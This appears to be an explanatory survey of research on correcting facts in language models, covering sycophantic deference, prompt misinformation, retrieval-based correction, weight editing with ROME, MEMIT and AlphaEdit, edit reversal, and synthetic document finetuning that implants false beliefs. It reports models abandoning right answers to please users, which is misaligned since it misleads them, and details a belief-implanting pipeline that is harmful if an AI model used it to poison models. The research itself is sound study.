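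One study tested four recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer. Each question included an added sentence supporting a plausible wrong option, and the study varied the source of that sentence. The models followed experts, reference works and a lookup tool more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

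Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models could use this information, the researchers gave them a separate task in which the best choice depended on who would see the response.

The grader experiment counts against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading. It counts less against the training explanation, because a habit that developers reinforced with approval could persist without it. The source of a claim also mattered somewhat, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger.

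Other results in the same work are harder to explain as a response to evidence. When the user merely wished for a wrong answer ("I'd be pleased if you said" that option), two small open models often abandoned right answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 58% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 74%. A wish is not evidence of which option is true. Perhaps any mention of an option makes a model more likely to choose it, but the results fit a model accommodating the user at least as well as one updating its beliefs.

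Deference and updating seem to depend partly on the same weights. In each of the two small models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, chosen using only examples of deference to users. On the kinds of message used to choose the weights, Llama then gave way 38% of the time, down from 57%, while zeroing random weights of similar size had no effect. The models also became less responsive to correct information from reliable sources. When Llama was initially wrong and a reliable source stated the right answer, the log-odds of that answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rose by an average of 6.14 before the change and 2.86 after it. For an answer that starts at a probability of 5%, the first rise would take it to 96% and the second to 48%.

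When the researchers chose the 1,000 weights using examples of updating on reliable sources instead of examples of deference, about a third were the same. They also repeated the original selection with new examples of deference, and 70–85% were the same.

Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. The suggestion was right in half of these questions. A user with a true correction may therefore have to work harder to get Opus 5 to accept it, while Sonnet 5's acceptance is almost no evidence that the correction was true.

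### Misleading a model and correcting it

Whether models accept true corrections more readily than false ones depends on the model and the set-up. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six simulated peers and let it answer again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their errors, up from 32.7%.

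The increases, 47 points against 19, exaggerate the difference. The baseline already gave the right answer three votes out of six, which left less room for improvement. The questions that the models initially got wrong were probably harder too, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. With unanimous peers, the models abandoned 62.9% of right answers and corrected 51.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 11 points. The average also hides large differences between models:

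| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, whatever it said. When a single user objected and stated an answer, the same model had accepted the right answer far more often than a wrong one. Whether a model is easier to mislead than to correct can therefore vary, even for the same model.

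Asking models to reason or reflect did not reliably make them better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. When Qu and colleagues had the models reason step by step, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer misled them 36.5% of the time instead of 63.9%, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections. Asking them to reflect before giving a final answer reduced harmful changes to 41.2%, but also reduced useful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. Much of this effect came from models returning to their initial answer, whether or not it was right.

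A model may follow false information in the prompt even when it can work out the right answer and has been told to correct the user. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put plausible but false equations into the prompts for 400 maths questions and tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. They scored each model only on questions that it had solved without the false equations. When they told the models to correct any misinformation, accuracy still fell by 10% to 72% relative to the same questions without misinformation. The models corrected the false equations accurately in 48% of cases, made faulty or incomplete corrections in 35%, and attempted none in 17%.

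Feng and colleagues also tested the timing of corrections by inserting accurate ones at different points in the models' written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-11B, a correction in the first step raised accuracy from 38% to about 77%, compared with 88% when the prompt contained no false equations. Later corrections helped less, probably because the models had already built on the error. If a long conversation rests on a mistake, starting again with the right fact at the top may therefore work better than correcting the model at the end. This is an extrapolation, because the corrections appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a user's message, and solving equations is different from recalling a stored fact.

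Training can reduce the errors that misinformation in a prompt causes. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples whose first step corrected the misinformation. Fine-tuning combined with an instruction to correct errors raised the model's accuracy on misleading prompts from 85.6% to 95.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from 98.0% to 95.7%.

### Corrections kept outside the weights

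Developers can make in-context corrections last by storing them in a database and adding the relevant ones to each prompt. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, a system that does this for a model that receives corrections one after another. For every question, a search retrieves up to five stored corrections, a small classifier discards the irrelevant ones, and the rest go into the prompt. If none remain, the unedited model answers as usual.

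LightEdit also lowers the old answer's chances on purpose. It does so only for the first token of the answer, because later tokens tend to follow from it. Its formula amounts to giving each candidate first token $t$ the score

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid C, q) - \alpha \log p(t \mid s, r)$$

Here $C$ is the set of selected corrections, and $s$ and $r$ are the subject and relation of the fact. The first term reflects how likely the token is with the correction in the prompt, and the second reflects how likely it is from the model's stored knowledge alone. Tokens that were already likely without the correction get a smaller boost.

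In an invented example, suppose that even with the correction in the prompt, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.45. Without the correction they have 0.90 and 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" go from 0.9 to

$$\frac{0.45}{0.50} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.02}\right)^{0.2} \approx 1.9$$

so "Canberra" now leads. The stored association has not changed at all; the method needs it in order to know what to suppress.

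After 1,000 corrections to a Llama model with eight billion weights, LightEdit gave the new answer to 95.4% of the original questions from the ZsRE dataset, compared with 89.8% when it used the prompt without suppression. On reworded questions, suppression raised the figure from 89.8% to 94.8%. Increasing suppression to $\alpha = 0.5$ lowered accuracy on the original questions to 86.9%. The classifier mattered most for unrelated questions, where 99.7% of answers stayed the same with it, compared with 46% without it.

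Jung and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared, but not whether the old one returned when a user objected. In HalluEditBench, facts placed in the prompt held up poorly under repeated objections. The LightEdit results don't show that suppressing one token would prevent this.

The chance that a user sees the old answer depends on how often the system finds the correction. If it does so for a share $r$ of relevant questions, and the old answer appears at rate $e_1$ with the correction in the prompt and $e_0$ without it, the overall rate is

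$$(1 - r)\,e_0 + r\,e_1$$

Suppose $e_0$ is 90%, $e_1$ is 2% and the system finds the correction 95% of the time. The old answer then appears in 6.4% of cases, and more than two-thirds of those come from failed searches. Improving retrieval would therefore help this system more than lowering $e_1$ would.

For many users this kind of suppression is enough. A company whose support assistant keeps quoting an old refund period needs customers to see the new one, and it can change a stored note more easily than a model's weights. The approach works well for facts that change often, provided that questions plainly concern those facts, every question goes through the same system, and an occasional lapse does little harm. It works less well when the model must use a fact that the prompt does not mention. A request to plan a visit to Australia's parliament may not retrieve a note about the capital,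 and the model may book flights to Sydney. The approach also does not help anyone who runs the model without the database, because the weights still contain the original error.

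## Editing one fact in the weights

A correction in the prompt works only when software adds it there. Knowledge editing changes the weights, so every copy of the edited model has the correction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, using an equation that sets what the matrix returns for one input but does not constrain the rest of the model. The later methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit modify this equation.

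### Causal tracing

ROME's inventors used an experiment called causal tracing to decide where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, they recorded the vector at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before these entered the first layer, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one vector, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

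$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer, $o$, by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. The inventors base their view that middle-layer MLPs recall facts on these results, which place the recall at the end of the subject's name.

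### The rank-one update

ROME edits $W$, the second matrix of such an MLP. The layer multiplies $W$ by a vector $k$, the key, and adds the result $Wk$, the value, to the residual stream. An edit requires a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer.

To find $k_*$, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the name's last token. To find $v_*$, it leaves the weights alone and replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector $z$. It then adjusts $z$ in small steps to reduce this loss:

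$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term falls as the new object $o^*$ becomes more likely after the prompt $p$, with each of the $N$ random openings $x_j$ placed before the prompt. The second term limits side effects by penalizing changes from the unedited model's predictions for a general prompt $p'$, such as "Australia is a". $P_z$ denotes the model's probabilities with the trial vector in place, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

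ROME then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The columns of $K$ are keys the layer ordinarily receives, and the matrix $C = KK^T$ summarizes them. ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and the superscript $T$ turns a column into a row. $\Lambda$ is the required change in value, $v_* - Wk_*$, divided by a number that makes the change exact at $k_*$. Multiplying the column $\Lambda$ by a single row gives a matrix of rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

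Applying $W'$ to an arbitrary key $k$ shows what happens elsewhere:

$$W'k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Every key gets the same change, multiplied by its own factor $\alpha(k)$, which is 1 for $k_*$ itself.

A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key returns itself. Let $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and

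$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Factor $\alpha$ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the edited key | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, at right angles to it | 0 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$, in between | 0.6 | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0, 1.4)$ |

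The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets 60% of the change. It should get all of it if it comes from the edited subject in an unusual sentence, and none if it comes from a different subject. The equation gives 60% in both cases because it uses only the angle between keys, adjusted by $C$. The adjustment reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For example, suppose $k_* = (1, 1)$ and ordinary text uses the second axis four times as heavily as the first, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. A key along the first axis then gets 80% of the change, and one along the second gets 20%.

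Suppose the first coordinate supports "Sydney" and the second "Canberra". With $v_* = (0, 1)$, the edited matrix no longer supports "Sydney". But if another layer adds $(3, 0)$ whenever the model reads "Australia", the total is $(3, 1)$, and the model still answers "Sydney". ROME adjusts $v_*$ until the whole model gives the new answer, so it might arrive at $(0, 8)$, for a total of $(3, 8)$. The model then answers "Canberra", but the other layer still supports "Sydney" as strongly as before, because the update changes only the edited matrix.

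The inventors acknowledge a related limit. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because their subjects differ and so have different keys. Correcting Australia's capital would likewise leave the key for "Sydney" unchanged, so the model would still complete "Sydney is the capital of" as it did before.

ROME did well on the tests of its time. After it edited GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the false new answer was more probable than the true one for all the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. The new answer's average lead fell from 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts to 62.7 on the reworded ones, so the edit was weaker on reworded prompts even when it passed. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1%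 before editing.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it 10,000 times in succession to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the model gave the new answer to only 21% of the questions. Their own method, MEMIT, solves for all the edits together:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

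$\Delta$ is the change to the matrix. The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and those of $R$ are the changes in value they need. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much existing facts count relative to new ones. MEMIT therefore balances the new facts against the existing ones, whereas ROME makes its edit exact. In the two-dimensional case with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the edited key gets half its change and returns $(0.5, 0.5)$. With $C_0$ a hundred times smaller, it gets 99% of the change.

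MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it were the hidden state at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and that vector, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers to the original questions and 89.7% to reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

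These edits inserted true facts from ZsRE, and the unedited model had given only 26.4% of them, so this experiment is closer to a real correction than those with CounterFact. The scores are probably too high, though, because success on ZsRE fell far when Yang and colleagues let edited models write freely. They also don't show what happened to the old answers. MEMIT changes more layers than ROME, but like ROME it searches for a vector that produces the new answer, and its equation doesn't require removing the old one.

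AlphaEdit puts a stricter limit on side effects. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and allow only changes that leave the values of those keys alone. They do this with a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any change the part that would affect the protected keys, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. The changes that survive lie in what mathematicians call the null space of $K_0$. The complete update is

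$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

$K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the solution stable.

In the two-dimensional case, suppose we protect the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose value ROME had altered, and leave out the stabilizing term. The edited matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

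The matrix returns $(0, 1)$ for the edited key, as required, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the protected one. But it now returns $(0.75, 0.25)$ for the key $(0, 1)$, whose value ROME had left unchanged. The protection has moved the side effect to a key outside the protected set. It could also work against a correction, because if a protected key arises when the model reads the edited fact in a different wording, the matrix will keep returning the old value for that wording.

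In large matrices, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little use (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ below 0.01) as free. A layer may have no such directions. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), one layer of a small 12-layer model had no eigenvalues below even 0.02, and the experimenters had to raise the threshold to 0.1. With that setting, AlphaEdit changed 1.2% to 3.2% of the model's answers about other people, depending on how the model had been trained, and MEMIT changed 0.9% to 2.2%.

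AlphaEdit helps most after a long series of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of CounterFact prompts with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6%, which left little room for improvement. Even with AlphaEdit, Llama 3's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the guarantee for sampled keys did not extend to all their neighbours. These figures don't measure whether the old association survives. The projection is not designed to protect that association, and it does not remove it.

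### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

The case for ROME as a way to replace stored facts rested partly on an agreement between tracing and editing. On average, edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best in the middle layers where causal tracing had found its strongest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. Using 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced each one and then edited it at different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

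$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If editing replaces a fact where it is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect explained 1.6% by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

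Tracing predicted editing success poorly partly because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But tracing also predicted poorly for less successful editing methods, for other measures of success and for GPT-2 XL. The same was true when the aim was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, where knowing the fact's location should help most. Tracing did best on a task designed to resemble it, in which the experimenters trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, but it explained only an additional 3% of the variance there.

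Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Their 2023 experiments covered two models with at most six billion weights, but Hochman and colleagues later found that newer models can retrieve a fact through alternative sets of layers, which fits this explanation.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about behavior more generally. They looked for the best edit at each candidate location in a model and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the old association was stored at the edited location, and so little evidence that the edit replaced it.

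### A single mask that reverses many edits

If an edit outweighs the old answer instead of erasing it, weakening the edit should bring the old answer back. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, from May 2026, Holmov and colleagues tried to do this for thousands of edits with one mask. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights matched with ones and sets the others to zero.

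They made 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact, each in its own copy of the matrix, and trained one mask on all of them. The training loss had three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} - S_{\max}) + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} + \delta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$ is the share of weights that the mask deletes, with a penalty above $S_{\max}$, or 10%. The restoration term compares the old object $o$ with the new one $o^*$ for a prompt $x$:

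$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} = -\big[\log P(o \mid x) - \log P(o^* \mid x)\big]$$

With $\delta = 3$, the penalty disappears once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. Training changed only the mask and left the edited weights fixed.

They then applied the mask to 1,700 further edits on different subjects but the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained the mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on another 1,000 edits. They counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one. Before masking, the old answer was already more probable for 0% to 7% of edits. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

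| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 10.0% | 82% | 17.80, 44.51, 25.68 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 9.46, 9.59, 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 7.43, 8.07, 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.80, 17.90, 19.00 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 9.46, 10.78, 12.53 |
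| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 7.43, 7.66, 7.74 |

In 60–78% of the unseen cases, the masked model's most likely next token also matched the original model's. The mask repaired some of the damage from ROME in GPT-2 XL and Qwen. One edit had raised perplexity to nearly 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. But the mask did damage of its own in Llama, where perplexity after MEMIT and masking was a third higher than the original model's.

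To see how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's MLP and attention raise the logit of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited contributed 35 times as much as before (4.55 compared with 0.13), and attention contributions jumped in the layers that followed. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but attention contributed far more around layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs behaved similarly for old and new answers. MEMIT showed the same pattern with smaller changes per layer. The mask removed the attention peaks but left most MLP contributions close to their original pattern. Holmov and colleagues call the peaks "overattention" and use them to explain how edits succeed.

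Their last experiment kept the mask active while ROME computed new edits. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%, across all types of relation.

### What the mask establishes

Reversing an edit does not by itself show that the edit only suppressed the old answer. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the edited weights $W' = W + \Delta$ restores the original model exactly, even if the edit had destroyed every trace of that answer. The mask is more informative because it was fixed before being applied to the test edits, and its training used neither their updates nor their old answers. Deleting weights cannot supply the native language of a person who was absent from the mask's training, so that answer must come from weights the edit left intact.

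If ROME always made its largest changes in the same places, the mask might still have worked by removing those changes. Holmov and colleagues found that only 18% of the deleted weights were among those ROME had changed most. They also report that in GPT-2 XL the total change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the change to the whole matrix, but a mask covering a tenth of the matrix could show that by chance. Deleting the weights ROME changed most also reverses over 90% of edits, but it requires deleting 30% of the matrix and knowing the original weights.

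*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives independent support, using a method that needs no training, no access to the original weights and no information about the edit. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. They expected a forceful edit to dominate the largest pieces, so they removed up to 15 of the largest. On 310 ROME edits, this restored the original model's next token in up to 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B.

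In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was nearly identical to the update (a similarity of 0.98), so removing it was close to simply subtracting the update. The similarity never approached that level in Llama 3, so the result there is stronger evidence that the old answer had survived elsewhere. Removing an edit was also easier than recovering the old answer. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 gave the new answer in 6% of cases, the original answer in 80%, and neither in about 14%.

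The evidence for a single shared mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the original fact survives. With the mask active, 38% of new edits still worked, so the masked weights are not strictly necessary for editing, contrary to what Holmov and colleagues claim. They also did not test a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the drop in successful edits came from general damage to the layer. On 1,000 edits from ten relations absent from training, the mask reversed 77% in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama. Since the measure compares two answers, a model with no preference between them would score about 50%.

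Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, found that edits also have parts they don't share. By shrinking selected entries within the largest pieces of the matrix, they reversed chosen edits while preserving many others. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, 74% of the edits they meant to keep gave the same output as before, compared with 21% when they removed the largest pieces whole. They expect edits to be separable only when a model has received a moderate number. This is compatible with the mask results, since edits could all depend on some shared weights and still differ in others, but it means that one mask does not capture everything an edit does.

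The analysis also doesn't prove that overattention causes edits to succeed. The logit lens shows how much attention adds to an answer's logit, which can grow without any change in where attention is directed. A head that copies from "Marie Curie" just as it did before the edit will add more if the edited layer has put a stronger signal there. Deleting that signal at its source would then lower the attention peaks too, even if attention only passed the signal on. Blocking the extra attention while leaving the edited matrix alone would separate these possibilities. Holmov and colleagues did not do that, but the old answer survives the edit in either case.

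How to interpret the reversal rates depends on what the models knew before editing. GPT-2 XL originally gave the true answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so for many facts, restoring the original may have meant returning to a weak preference for the true answer over an arbitrary false one. In Llama, the new answer had an average probability of 0.02% even after successful ROME edits, which suggests that the measurement scored a form of the word that Llama rarely produces. If the reversal rates rely on the same scoring, the safer figure for Llama is how often the masked and original models' top tokens agree, which is 72% for ROME and 65% for MEMIT.

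Between 18% and 32% of the unseen edits did not reverse. In those cases, the edit may have overwritten the old association, or the mask may have been too coarse to restore it. The experiment does not show which. The rate was lowest for the largest model under both methods, but three models from three families do not establish a trend, and the largest has only seven billion weights. Holmov and colleagues did not examine overattention in that model.

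All the edits also replaced true answers with false ones, so the reversal rates may overstate how often an isolated error would return. A test of real corrections would start with answers the model had wrong, edit in the right ones, and check whether a mask trained on other corrections brings the errors back. Until someone runs this test, it is safest to assume that an error corrected with ROME or MEMIT may still be in the model, especially if it was widespread in the training text.

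The mask experiment did not include AlphaEdit, which was left for future work. Youssef et al. and Jiang et al. both included AlphaEdit in their reversal experiments, but neither group tested whether a mask trained on some of its edits would undo others. The results also don't apply to ordinary training on documents, which adjusts many layers at once and doesn't depend on a single key.

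## Retraining on the corrected fact

In ordinary fine-tuning, what a model learns about a fact depends on the texts it trains on, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a change for a chosen prompt. To correct a model that answers "Sydney", a developer could train it on the bare sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", on many paraphrases of that sentence, or on thousands of varied documents that presuppose the fact, such as travel guides, embassy notices and news reports from parliament.

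### From a bare sentence to varied documents

At each position in a text, training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. Training pushes each logit in the direction opposite its derivative. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 98% and "Canberra" 2%. When it trains on the bare sentence, "Sydney" gets a downward push of 0.98 and "Canberra" an upward push of the same size. By the time "Canberra" reaches 98%, both pushes have shrunk to 0.02, and training on that sentence has almost stopped. The loss is then small whether the weights have lost their link to Sydney or still contain it but favor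 Canberra more strongly. Fine-tuning, like editing, does not require the old answer to be removed.

Training on a bare sentence also applies these pushes in only one context. A change that works only after the words "The capital of Australia is" would lower the loss on that sentence but leave it high on a notice inviting diplomats to a reception in Canberra. Unless a model memorizes every document, it can lower the loss across a varied set only by making the link available from many contexts. This is a reason to expect varied documents to produce a deeper correction, but it is not evidence that they do.

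There is little evidence about training on a bare sentence. The nearest comparison is HalluEditBench, where fine-tuning a model on individual facts improved its answers to reworded questions only slightly, if at all. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared paraphrases with varied documents. It always used 40,000 training texts about a false fact, but varied how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, every text paraphrased the same description of the fact.

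Training on varied documents instead of paraphrases made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it helped greatly with questions whose answers depended on the fact. A test with only direct questions would therefore show little difference between the two methods. The comparison did not include training on a single repeated sentence, but this would probably not have done better than the paraphrases on the indirect questions, since the paraphrases restated several paragraphs of detail.

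### Synthetic document finetuning

The method that Slocum and colleagues used to produce varied documents is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They adapted it from a pipeline that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published in April 2025. It works as follows:

1. The developers write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
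2. A language model lists types of document that could convey the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then comes up with ideas for specific documents of each type and writes them.
3. A language model criticizes and revises the documents.
4. The developers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the model to predict every token in this mixture except the tags.

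The universe context settles questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Without an agreed answer, the generated documents might contradict each other. The results improved substantially when the documents were consistent with the universe context and stated the fact clearly, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the fact to famous institutions, invented ones or none.

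A model that trains only on documents about one subject learns to bring it up everywhere. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, it might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy. The tags and web pages limit this side effect. The web pages give the model practice on other subjects. The tag becomes a cue for the implanted subject, so the model is less likely to mention it when the tag is absent. With both measures, models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

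Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA, one of the methods in HalluEditBench. It leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns and $BA$ has rank 64, the two narrow matrices contain about a million numbers, or 1.6% as many as $W$. Slocum and colleagues also tried rank 1, the same rank as a ROME update. At that rank, one pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes implanted the facts strongly. A rank-one change can therefore have wide effects if the training text requires them, although LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

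Models usually began to favor a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. For fairly plausible facts, repeating a smaller set worked about as well as using the full set. For an implausible claim about programmers' comments, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same lowered the share of answers that matched the claim from 80% to 50%.

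### The test with 24 false facts

To compare SDF with other methods, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights, one fact at a time. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Number of facts | Example | Knowledge it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
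| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf | Events reported in the training text |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | None that the model has |

The last class provides little evidence about corrections, because the model had no old answer to replace and often favored the false version before any training. In the other three classes, the old answer was true and the new one false.

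For the prompting method, the researchers had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each universe context into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit. These claims were difficult for AlphaEdit because it links one subject to one object. A claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer version produces a key that mixes the subject with the words around it. Generating more edits per claim did not help consistently. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that it handles detailed stories badly, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a simple fact such as a country's capital.

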